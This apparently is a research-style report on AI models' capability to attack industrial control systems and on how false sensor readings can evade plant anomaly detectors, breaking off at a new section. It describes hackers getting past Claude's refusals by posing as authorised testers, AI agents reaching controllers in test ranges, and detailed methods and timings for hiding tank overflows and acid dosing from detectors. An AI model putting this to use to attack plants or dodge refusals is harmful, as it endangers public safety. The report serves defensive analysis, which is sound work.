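The April failure does not show how the model would have handled the industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The newer version, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the same model. Its three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the best result on this test range went from three steps to all seven in about three months.

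Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In a real plant, each failed attempt could expose the attacker, which is a serious drawback for a model that fails seven times out of ten.

Attackers can partly make up for missing skill by spending more money on running a model. AISI found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use, so each tenfold increase lets the model complete about the same number of additional steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular expertise from the person running the model.

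AISI doesn't seem to have published Cooling Tower results for newer models. Booz Allen, a consulting company that works mainly for the US government, ran the closest later test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated testbed that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers told the models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight objectives.

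One model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Another found a server with open connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there, it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing false information to the operators, the same combination that hid the overflow in the simulated tank attack. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. The models had to wait for human approval before taking any physical action.

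Unlike AISI's ranges, the testbed had firewalls, separated network zones and security software on its computers. These defenses slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal communication protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models did in a single run what used to take several specialists days of work.

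Booz Allen's result is much more worrying than AISI's, but it doesn't show that a model can supply the process knowledge needed to wreck a plant. Taking over a display or moving an arm mainly requires access. The intruder at the Israeli food producer also had to know that certain valves would flood the compressors. Help Net Security mentions no objective that required such knowledge, and no detector that checks sensor readings against each other.

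Narrower experiments show that the models still rely on people. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC to a related device. Once they could run their own code on the device, AI produced several working follow-up programs within minutes. However, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers saw significant hurdles to a model doing this without human guidance.

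In the other experiment, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude re-enact attacks on a physical and digital model of a water-treatment plant. Anthropic cites PNNL's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had first built software around Claude, including ready-made tools for acting on the network. The experiment was for defence, since re-enacting an attack lets engineers test their protections.

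### Planning an attack

In a study published in October 2026, the security company Frenos tested only the ability of AI models to plan an attack. It told ten models about an industrial target, the access they already had, the available actions and the goal. The models had to put the actions in a workable order, and Frenos used a simulation to check whether each plan would reach the goal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulator runs.

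The headline figure of 90% applies to only three of the ten models tested. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos tested six leading commercial models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best three commercial models scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, and the other three scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, higher than the weaker three commercial models, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2%.

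A low score can still be useful to an attacker. Frenos distinguishes consistency, the share of attempts that succeed, from coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model succeeds at least once. If a model succeeds 31.9% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one workable plan in five attempts is

$$1-(1-0.319)^5\approx 0.85$$

In practice, a model may keep succeeding on the easy routes and failing on the hard ones, so retrying would help less than this suggests. An attacker also needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Frenos had a simulator for this, but most intruders would have to test their plans on the plant itself.

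According to Yeni Şafak, the plans sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access that the model did not have, and Frenos did not show that the models could find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. The company has not named the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Frenos also has something to gain from alarming results, because it sells a platform that simulates attacks on OT networks, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

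Academic researchers have begun similar work with public data. In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) had four leading models plan coordinated attacks on industrial networks and tested the plans against two network monitoring systems, one open-source and one commercial. Their dataset contains 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated, recorded over 24 hours on a testbed with real power-grid equipment. Other researchers can use it to train detectors, which they can't do with Frenos's scores.

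### Which US warnings concern OT?

US agencies issued several warnings about AI-assisted attacks in the second half of 2026, but only the August one is specifically about industrial equipment. That warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), describes attackers who use AI to write scripts for breaking into PLCs and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, then use known weaknesses and public information. Their main targets include factories, energy companies, waterworks and chemical plants.

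The agencies think the attackers are exploring these plants and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. They report no physical damage. They say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers are using AI against OT, but it doesn't show that the AI can work out what to do with a controller once it has access.

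The autumn warnings mostly concern ordinary hacking with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions with little supervision. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source framework for running such agents. Attackers have used it since August against targets including energy and manufacturing companies, and some gained privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

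On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to many incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers may not have reached any industrial equipment, since theft from a water company's billing system would also count as such an incident. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

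Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the FBI's announcement of 5 December also mentions critical infrastructure, but that its advice concerns exposed online services, employee and supplier portals, and cloud systems, all of which are IT. Break-ins to IT systems still matter to a plant because most attacks on OT begin in office IT. In the Monterrey case, an agent moved from stealing data to looking for the control system.

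For now, the agents are also easy to detect. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes them as trading stealth for speed, so they are likely to trigger decoys and tripwires. An attacker trying to fool a learned detector needs that stealth, because the attack must go unnoticed while a tank slowly fills.

### Skill at attacking models

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns breaking into networks, which is a different skill from fooling a machine-learning model. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tests whether an AI agent can break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent receives a paper describing a defence for an image classifier, along with the defence's code. It must then write a program that alters images slightly so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. Scoring is simple because anyone can run the classifier on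 the altered images and count the mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work. They got 51 versions of defences from 46 papers working. They then added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, with code written to be easy to analyse.

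An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises implement the same kinds of defence, so a large part of the difficulty was dealing with messy research code. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, but giving a model the paper describing the attack did not help much.

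Nobody seems to have published newer scores, and these are a poor guide to what today's models can do. AISI reports that the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 4.2 months from late 2024. If that pace held from March 2025 to December 2026, models can now complete tasks about 30 times as long. Since messy code was the main obstacle, current models would very probably break far more than 21% of the real defences.

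A high score would still not show that a model can deceive a plant's detector. The benchmark provides white-box access, which an intruder rarely has, and altered pixels don't have to agree with each other as tank levels, flows and pressures do. But Erba and Tippenhauer defeated several detectors with recorded or constant readings, which takes no skill in machine learning. AI help with the mathematics would matter mainly against better detectors, such as the one in their experiment that compared three sensors.

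### What restricted access and refusals can achieve

Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service, can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse, ban users and keep their strongest models from the public. In Monterrey, these measures did not stop the attacker from using Claude for most of the work.

Refusals miss some attacks, partly because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. In a 2025 spying campaign, hackers got round Claude's refusals by falsely telling it that it was an employee of a security firm doing authorised testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. PNNL's researchers made similar requests for legitimate reasons, and a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders. Monitoring can still catch such attacks. Anthropic says that it disrupted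 the spying campaign, which it could do because the attackers were using its service. It also found that the campaign used no more techniques than moderately dangerous attackers do. The campaign stood out for how the agent coordinated those techniques, so a developer who looks only for unusual ones would miss the most serious cases.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two such models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. On the cyber ranges, it was closer to a model from November 2025. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

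Refusals hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times. A cyber-range run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

If the lag held, open-weight models would catch up between September and December 2026 with the version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower in May. AISI warns against this kind of projection because that model was an unusually large jump. A Booz Allen ranking of 18 models also suggests a wider gap at the top. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80 on attacks against a corporate network, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 37 and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36. Booz Allen's *The Offensive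 Frontier* found that only one of the 18 models could carry out a complete attack.

That ranking depends heavily on the software used with the model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, but The Next Web reports that pairing models with inexpensive attack software was enough to change the ranking. Restricting the best models is less effective if better software can make up much of the difference between them and weaker ones. Software is also as easy to copy as a model is to download. ARTEX's developer made its code repository unavailable on 8 October, but copies kept spreading.

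Ordinary criminals may not need the best models. The FBI found that cheap DeepSeek models were the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX servers, partly because they showed no obvious safeguards when attackers described their work as security testing. Criminals who want closed models can steal access. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which attackers used stolen account keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

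Restricting access to AI models probably does more to prevent attacks on plants than to prevent data theft. No model completed Cooling Tower until an unreleased version of Mythos Preview did, and in Frenos's test only three closed models planned attacks reliably. Withholding such models could delay less capable attackers by several months. That is long enough for plants to change default passwords and take PLCs off the internet, but not to replace insecure old controllers.

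### Does the 2020 forecast still hold?

Machine learning now helps unskilled attackers break into networks, contrary to Cary and Cebul's forecast. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Claude also gave the Monterrey attacker knowledge of OT that the attacker apparently lacked. The attacker may have been a capable hacker in other respects, so the case doesn't show what a complete beginner could do.

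AI also weakens the protection that plants got from being different from one another. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets. According to Help Net Security, Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that cheap agents can now examine any organisation closely, including its unusual and forgotten systems. An attacker may still have to work to understand an obscure control system at a small waterworks, but no longer needs to find an expert willing to spend weeks on it.

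The forecast has held up better for physical damage. In the six months before October 2026, attackers caused flooding or loss of pressure at water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. This is weak evidence that the attackers didn't use AI, since victims see the commands that reach their equipment but usually not how the attacker prepared them. But there is no known case of AI enabling an unskilled attacker to damage a plant.

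Booz Allen's test suggests that this probably won't last. The models it tested reached the controllers with little information and almost no help, which removes several of the obstacles that Cary and Cebul expected to stop unskilled attackers. The main remaining obstacle is knowing which changes would do serious damage, and no published test has measured how well current models can work that out for an unfamiliar plant.

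## How can a detector's weaknesses be found without seeing inside it?

An intruder who has reached a plant's controllers may not know the parameters or alarm threshold of its learned detector, but can look for weaknesses in two ways. One is to feed the detector altered readings and watch which ones raise an alarm. The other is to train a surrogate model on similar data, prepare an attack against it, and rely on that attack also working on the real detector.

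### Asking the detector or imitating it

In the earlier tank example, the detector expects a level of 0.70 and sounds the alarm when the reported level is too far below that. A black-box attacker sees only whether the alarm sounds. Suppose a reading of 0.40 sets it off and 0.70 does not. The attacker can repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining range, trying 0.55 (alarm), 0.625 (no alarm), 0.5875 (alarm) and 0.606 (no alarm). These four trials show that the limit is between 0.5875 and 0.606. It is actually about 0.602. But two of the trials set off the alarm, giving a watchful operator two warnings. A detector that monitors dozens of signals takes many more trials.

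Using a surrogate is much harder to notice, because the attacker prepares on another computer. The attacker needs data that resemble the detector's training data, and ideally some of the detector's outputs too. A defender might notice someone copying months of readings from the historian, but would see nothing more until the attack. If the surrogate is poor, however, the attacker may not find out until the real detector raises an alarm.

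Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could realistically query a detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) rules out queries in plants because each one could raise the alarm. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also gives its attacker no feedback, on the grounds that outsiders cannot reach a working detector. Its attacker trains a surrogate on harmless network traffic collected beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues do allow queries, and their most dramatic results depend on them.

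### Learning by listening

In an early version of the surrogate route, the attacker intercepts readings on their way to the PLC and learns from them what normal looks like, without needing any verdicts from the detector. Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) described this attack in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, arguing against a common belief that only an attacker with detailed knowledge of a plant could slip false readings past its detector.

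The attacker trains two neural networks against each other as a generative adversarial network. One produces false readings that differ from the real ones by an amount the attacker has chosen. The other is the surrogate detector, which learns to tell false readings from real ones. As the surrogate improves, the first network has to produce more convincing readings. When the surrogate can no longer tell the difference, the attacker assumes that the plant's detector can't either.

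Feng and colleagues tried this on data from a laboratory gas pipeline, where pressure normally ran from 0 to 40 units. They aimed to report a pressure 4 or 8 units too low, and in every version of the test, more than 80% of the false readings came within one unit of that target. The detector forecast the pressure with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. With a threshold expected to give two false alarms per thousand readings, the detector caught almost none of the false data. At one reading every two seconds, that threshold already means about 86 false alarms a day.

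The generated false readings set off fewer alarms than the real ones. The real pressure jumps when operators intervene, so the false readings fitted the forecast better. An unusually close fit to the forecast might therefore itself be a warning sign.

In the second test, on SWaT, the attacker shifted two water-quality readings in opposite directions by a tenth of their range. An attempt succeeded if a chemical dosing pump started at the wrong time before the detector raised an alarm. Of 1,000 simulated attempts, nearly all succeeded when the threshold was high enough to avoid false alarms on the training data. About 40% succeeded when the threshold allowed one false alarm per hundred readings, which for SWaT would be 864 false alarms a day.

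A cumulative detector, which adds up residuals so that small persistent errors eventually trigger an alarm, did no better at a tolerable false-alarm rate. With one expected false alarm an hour, it missed 80% to 90% of the attempts. Its miss rate fell to about 20% only with one false alarm every three minutes, which few operators would accept.

Two choices made the attack easier than it would be in practice. First, Feng and colleagues gave their network a window of ten readings because the detector used ten, which a real attacker would have had to guess. Second, their networks in the pipeline test went through about 31 hours of data 50 times, although they say that an attacker generally cannot store intercepted data and must learn from it live. Collecting that much data live would take about 64 days. Storing data now looks easier than they assumed, since intruders can copy a historian. Even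 without stored data, 64 days is well within the 185 days that attackers spent preparing on average in the incidents described earlier.

### Fourteen detectors under the same attack

Ghosh and colleagues built benchmarking software called FEVA-ICS to compare detectors fairly, and ran it on 14 of them. Ten use SWaT data and four use BATADAL. They assume an attacker who sits between the sensors and the PLCs and can change sensor readings but not the commands that drive pumps and valves. Changing commands would usually take deeper control of a PLC, and a command that only turns a pump on or off can't be changed subtly. The attacker doesn't know what type of model the detector uses or how it preprocesses its data, but can find out whether a given input raises an alert.

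As explained earlier, the false readings must stay within range and change smoothly. The formal limit on smoothness is

$$\lVert \delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert_2 < 2\tau$$

Here *δ* is the set of changes made to the sensors at one time step, and *τ* sets how fast those changes may vary. A detector that moves a four-step window forward one step at a time processes most readings four times, so each altered reading must also have the same value in every window that contains it.

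The query-based attack, CorrShift, adds a rule that related sensors move together. It takes one minute of SWaT data and shifts each sensor's readings by a constant 1% of that sensor's range. It raises the readings of one sensor and of those that tend to rise with it, and lowers the readings of those that tend to fall when it rises. Then it checks the detector's verdicts, tries again starting from a different sensor, and keeps the version that causes the most errors. Because the shift is the same throughout the minute, the attack works whether the detector processes one reading at a time or several.

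Correlation is only a rough substitute for physics, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. If the reported inflow to a tank goes up by 1%, the level should climb slightly faster rather than shift up by a fixed amount. A detector that calculated the water balance might catch the mismatch, although it could also be too small to distinguish from sensor noise. The attack also assumes that the intruder can alter every sensor reading in the plant, which in SWaT means those of all six PLCs.

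The constraints don't cover every kind of manipulation either. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on industrial intrusion detection that changes only the arrival times of network data, not their values, so checking the values won't reveal it.

The table shows each detector before and after CorrShift. "Retrained" marks two detectors that had also been trained on altered readings, a defence called adversarial training.

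| Detector | Accuracy before | Precision before | Recall before | Accuracy after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWaT** | | | | | |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 99% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 98.5% | 90% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedforward network with smoothing filter | 97.8% | 96% | 85% | 67.4% | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 96.0% | 82% | 85% | 12.1% | 100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 96.0% | 97% | 69% | 12.4% | 0% |
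| Deep network with LSTM layers | 91.4% | 63% | 70% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Decision tree | 84.7% | 44% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.4% | 43% | 85% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes, retrained | 84.4% | 43% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 81.6% | 58% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| **BATADAL** | | | | | |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.0% | 25% | 55% | 3.8% | 37% |
| Kernel regression | 70.2% | 20% | 63% | 0.1% | 0% |
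| Decision tree | 68.3% | 16% | 51% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Decision tree, retrained | 67.1% | 12% | 59% | 26.3% | 37% |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, because it means the detector raised an alarm on all the normal data and missed every attack. The test combines an attacker's two possible aims, hiding attacks and causing false alarms, but a real intruder would probably choose one. Recall is the relevant measure for hiding an attack, and ten of the 14 detectors lost almost all their recall.

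### Which of these results mean something?

Ghosh and colleagues say two detectors, the support vector machine and the feedforward network, kept some robustness. This is wrong for the support vector machine. Its recall is 100% and its accuracy is 12.1%, which is the share of attack data in SWaT, and a detector gets exactly those numbers by flagging everything. The attack failed to hide anything, but it fully achieved its other aim of causing false alarms, which would leave operators unable to tell attacks from normal operation.

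The feedforward network seems to have withstood the alterations better. It still caught 98% of the attack data, but its false alarms rose from about 0.5% to about 37% of the normal data. The network smooths each signal over 101 readings before classifying it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this dampens the alterations, which is plausible because each shift lasts only 60 readings.

Many of the other detectors performed poorly even before the attack, so breaking them doesn't prove much. Eight of the 14 were less accurate than a detector that never raises an alarm, which would score about 88% on SWaT and 90% on BATADAL. The four BATADAL detectors had a precision of 12% to 25%, compared with about 10% for random alarms. Two of them set their alarm threshold at the 75th percentile of the scores, which guaranteed many false alarms, whereas *PhaseNet++* used the 99th.

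That leaves six reasonably good detectors, all on SWaT. Four of them lost all their recall, including the convolutional network, which went from nearly perfect (99.7%) to wrong every time. This is the most important result in the table, because a plant operator could not have guessed from the network's original score that shifts of 1% could do this.

The exact zeros still call for some caution. The algorithm printed in the paper records the most successful alteration so far and doesn't reset that record when it moves on to the next minute. If implemented exactly as printed, it would fool the detector for one whole minute and then paste that same false minute over all the later ones. A single success would produce a perfect score, with readings that no longer followed what the plant was doing. The code that produced the results may not have this flaw.

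### How good a copy does an attacker need?

The other half of the benchmark attacks the same detectors through surrogate models. Before training a surrogate, the attacker estimates the length of the detector's window, which is the number of time steps used for each verdict. Suppose 100 readings produce 97 verdicts and 200 readings produce 197. Each extra reading adds one verdict, so the window moves one step at a time, and the three missing verdicts mean it is four steps long.

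The detectors' verdicts were easy to copy. For nine of the 14 detectors, the simplest surrogate, a small network with three layers, agreed with the target more than 95% of the time. For the other five, the best of three surrogates agreed 76% to 90% of the time. These figures overstate how well the surrogates learned to copy the detectors, because most of the data are normal. The one-class support vector machine raised an alarm on only about 9% of the unaltered data, so a surrogate that never raised an alarm would have agreed with it about 91% of the time. The actual surrogate agreed 99.8% of the time, so it did learn something.

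However, an accurate copy did not lead to a strong attack. The surrogate matched 98% of the random forest's classifications. When Ghosh and colleagues used the surrogate's gradients to alter the data, either in one step or in many small ones, the random forest still detected about 71% of the attack data. CorrShift had reduced the detection rate to zero.

This comparison isn't quite even, because the gradient attacks could shift readings recorded during an attack by only 0.1% of their range, a tenth of CorrShift's limit. But when the researchers raised the gradient attacks' limit to 10% for the random forest, it still caught 71% to 79%. Agreement on ordinary data is apparently a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes on altered data. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that one altered reading appears in several overlapping windows, and the gradient in each may indicate a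 different change.

### When does an attack transfer?

Two detectors trained on the same plant's data must learn much the same relationships, such as that running pumps fill tanks, so they may share weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by altering data to fool one detector and then running the altered data through another. The rates below are the share of altered examples that also fooled the second detector.

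| Prepared against | Tried on | Data | One-step gradient attack | CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network with LSTM layers | Random forest | SWaT | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Decision tree | Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The paper treats the 0.12 as a failure and attributes it to the detectors' different handling of time. The decision tree uses the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of four consecutive time steps, while the convolutional network classifies each time step separately. A change can push a four-step summary over the tree's decision boundary without pushing any single time step over the network's. In the other three pairs, both detectors use four-step windows.

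This is plausible, but the number suggests another explanation. To four decimal places it is 0.1214 for both methods of attack, and 12.14% of the SWaT test data are attack data. The convolutional network would produce exactly this figure if it called every altered row normal, because it would be wrong about all the attacks and right about all the normal data. In that case the "failed" transfer hid every attack without causing a false alarm, which is what an intruder would want most. A fault in how the network received the altered data could also have made it give the same answer to everything. The published figures don't show which happened.

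If the rates count every wrong verdict, as this match suggests, the BATADAL figures also look too high. The decision tree already misclassified about 32% of the unaltered data, so the attack would not account for all of its 0.74 rate. The sample is also small, with only four of the roughly one hundred pairs that the 14 detectors allow.

Earlier work also complicates the explanation about time. Erba and colleagues prepared false readings with an autoencoder trained only on normal BATADAL data. The readings worked against three detectors: an autoencoder, an LSTM network that uses eight time steps and a convolutional network that uses two. The results may differ because the attacks have different aims. CorrShift searches for a small change that pushes one particular detector over its limit. Erba and colleagues' autoencoder makes abnormal data look normal, which should help against any detector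 that has learned what normal data looks like.

Transfer can also work against a commercial product. *FASER-IN* (2025) examined a common intrusion detection system for industrial networks that uses proprietary methods and relies on rules, not a learned model. The researchers built a surrogate and prepared attacks that succeeded 69.57% of the time against the surrogate and 56.52% of the time against the product. The sample may have been small, since these percentages would fit as few as 23 attempts, with 16 and 13 successes.

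### Could an intruder do this in a working plant?

CorrShift, as tested, could not run against a live detector. SWaT has 24 sensors, and the attack tries each one as a starting point before choosing a version of each minute of data. A live detector receives data only as the plant produces them, so 24 trials would take 24 minutes, and the minute being altered would already have passed. The benchmark avoids this problem because each of its detectors is a software function that can be called repeatedly on a table of readings and returns verdicts immediately. To run the attack this way, an intruder would need to steal a working copy of the plant's own detector, including its trained parameters. That copy would give white-box access, so the intruder could compute gradients directly for many types of model.

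Watching the detector without sending it anything is more realistic. Alarms might appear on an operator's display or in messages to the security team, and an intruder who had broken into the right computer could read them. Dragos has seen groups take alarm data from plants, though this data need not include a learned detector's output. The surrogates in the benchmark learned from data in which 10% to 12% of the rows were attacks, but an intruder who watched a quiet plant for a month would see few alarms, and those would be false. A surrogate trained on that data would learn little about where the detector's limit lies.

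Representative normal data are much easier to get, and a small amount seems to be enough. Erba and colleagues tested this on WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 monitored signals. An attacker who had recorded just 16 hours of normal operation, and could alter all the signals, reduced the detector's recall from 68% to 24%. With the full 14 days of recordings, recall fell only to 31%, so the extra data did not help. A plant whose behaviour changes with the seasons or the product would probably require longer recordings.

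*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* stresses that frequent changes to the detector are an obstacle for attackers. These changes matter less to an attacker who imitates the plant instead, because pumps and tanks change far less often than software. If the plant does change, an intruder who still has access can record another 16 hours of data.

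So for plants, the methods that learn from normal data are a more credible threat than the query attack, although the query attack had more spectacular results. Ghosh and colleagues themselves call for future work on attacks that use neither queries nor surrogates. The intruder's remaining difficulties are practical. One person can rarely rewrite every reading at once on a real network, and the false readings have to stay convincing while the equipment does something different from what they show.

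## Can false sensor readings hide physical damage?

In experiments, false readings have hidden real manipulations of a water plant from a machine-learning detector for minutes at a time. Whether they can hide a manipulation long enough for a tank to overflow depends mainly on how much error the detector tolerates and whether the false readings also reach the PLC.

### How long a tank can drift unnoticed

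A plant's owner can calculate in advance the most damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and keeps every false reading just inside the limit. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calls this a zero-alarm attack and recommends it as a benchmark.

Suppose a PLC keeps the water in a tank 40 cm below the rim. Once a minute, a detector takes the last reported level, adds the change that the inflow and outflow should have caused, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the new reported level by more than 0.5 cm. An attacker falsifies the level sensor so that its reading falls another 0.5 cm behind the real level every minute. The PLC lets in extra water to keep the reported level steady, and the real level rises. No alarm sounds, because each prediction starts from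 the previous false reading, so the detector measures only the 0.5 cm of error added since then. After an hour the water is 30 cm higher than reported, and after 80 minutes it reaches the rim.

A mass balance over a longer period compares all the water that has entered and left since a trusted starting point with the total change in the reported level. If it tolerates a mismatch of 10 cm, the attacker has to stop after 20 minutes to avoid detection, when the water is still 30 cm below the rim. But flow meters have small errors too, and these add up. If they could amount to 0.1 cm a minute, the tolerance has to grow by 6 cm an hour, and a patient attacker could still bring the water to the rim in five hours. An attacker who can also falsify the flow meters can hide the mismatch.

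An independent level switch is simpler. A float 10 cm below the rim would cut the power to the pumps when the water reached it, after 60 minutes, whatever the level sensor reported. The tank wouldn't overflow unless the switch failed or the attacker could disable it.

### An alarm that remembers

The detector in this example is memoryless, because it judges each error separately. A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running total instead:

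$$S_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-b\right)$$

Here *r* is the residual at step *k*, and *b* is an allowance set slightly above the usual error so that the total *S* stays near zero during normal operation. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *θ*, and *S* then resets to zero.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 cm and *θ* is 1 cm. The attacker's error of 0.5 cm a minute now adds 0.4 cm a minute to the total, so the alarm sounds in the third minute. An attacker who knows both numbers can make one jump of 1.1 cm, which brings the total exactly to the threshold, and then continue at 0.1 cm a minute. Reaching the rim this way takes six and a half hours instead of 80 minutes.

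The rule therefore limits how fast the hidden error can grow, but not how large it eventually becomes. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives a limit on the eventual size, but only for plants in which disturbances die away by themselves. For such plants, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, the limit is at least twice as high for a common memoryless test as for a cumulative sum. A tank isn't such a plant, because extra water stays until something removes it.

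Such an attack leaves another trace, because its errors all fall on one side of zero, while normal errors fall on both. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check for this. To pass it, the attacker must mix in errors of the opposite sign, keeping them as close to zero as possible. If half of the errors had to be of this kind, the 80 minutes would become about 160.

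*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses the worst-case calculation to compare detectors. It measures how far an attacker can push the plant per unit of time without raising an alarm, and compares this with the average time between false alarms. Recall can't be used for this comparison because it is zero by definition when the attacker adapts to every threshold. Most of the earlier detectors reviewed in the paper were memoryless.

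Researchers tested a memoryless alarm and a cumulative alarm on a real water-treatment testbed. The PLC stopped filling a tank when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to hide an error of 30 cm. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the PLC closed the inlet too late. In 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the memoryless alarm allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it produced many false alarms. The cumulative alarm prevented spills at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

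One tank would have about eight false alarms a day, and a plant with 30 such tanks would have about 250. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight hours of normal operation, which would have included about three false alarms.

In another stage of the testbed, the attacker reported a falsely high pH, so the PLC kept adding acid. Water with a pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. The cumulative alarm had caught all of the cruder attacks that Urbina and colleagues tried first, but an attacker who adapted to it could still push the pH below 5. This took less than three minutes with two of the researchers' models of the process, and just over five minutes with the most detailed one. Either way, an operator would have little time to react.

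### Evasion as an optimisation problem

A learned detector that combines dozens of signals has no simple tolerance that an attacker can stay within, so the attacker has to search for suitable readings. Erba and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{x}_i-(x_i+\delta_i)\right)^2$$

Here *x* is a sensor's real reading, *δ* is the change the attacker makes to it, and *x̂* is the detector's reconstruction. The attacker wants to get the reconstruction error below the alarm threshold, but *δ* has to be zero for every sensor they don't control, and they have to calculate it before the next reading is due.

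The harmful action must also continue, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If the attacker has taken over a pump and the false readings go only to the detector, the pump keeps running whatever the readings are. If the pump runs only because the PLC receives a falsely low level, some choices of *δ* will switch it off. This difference explains most of the disagreement between the published experiments.

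### When the false readings reach only the detector

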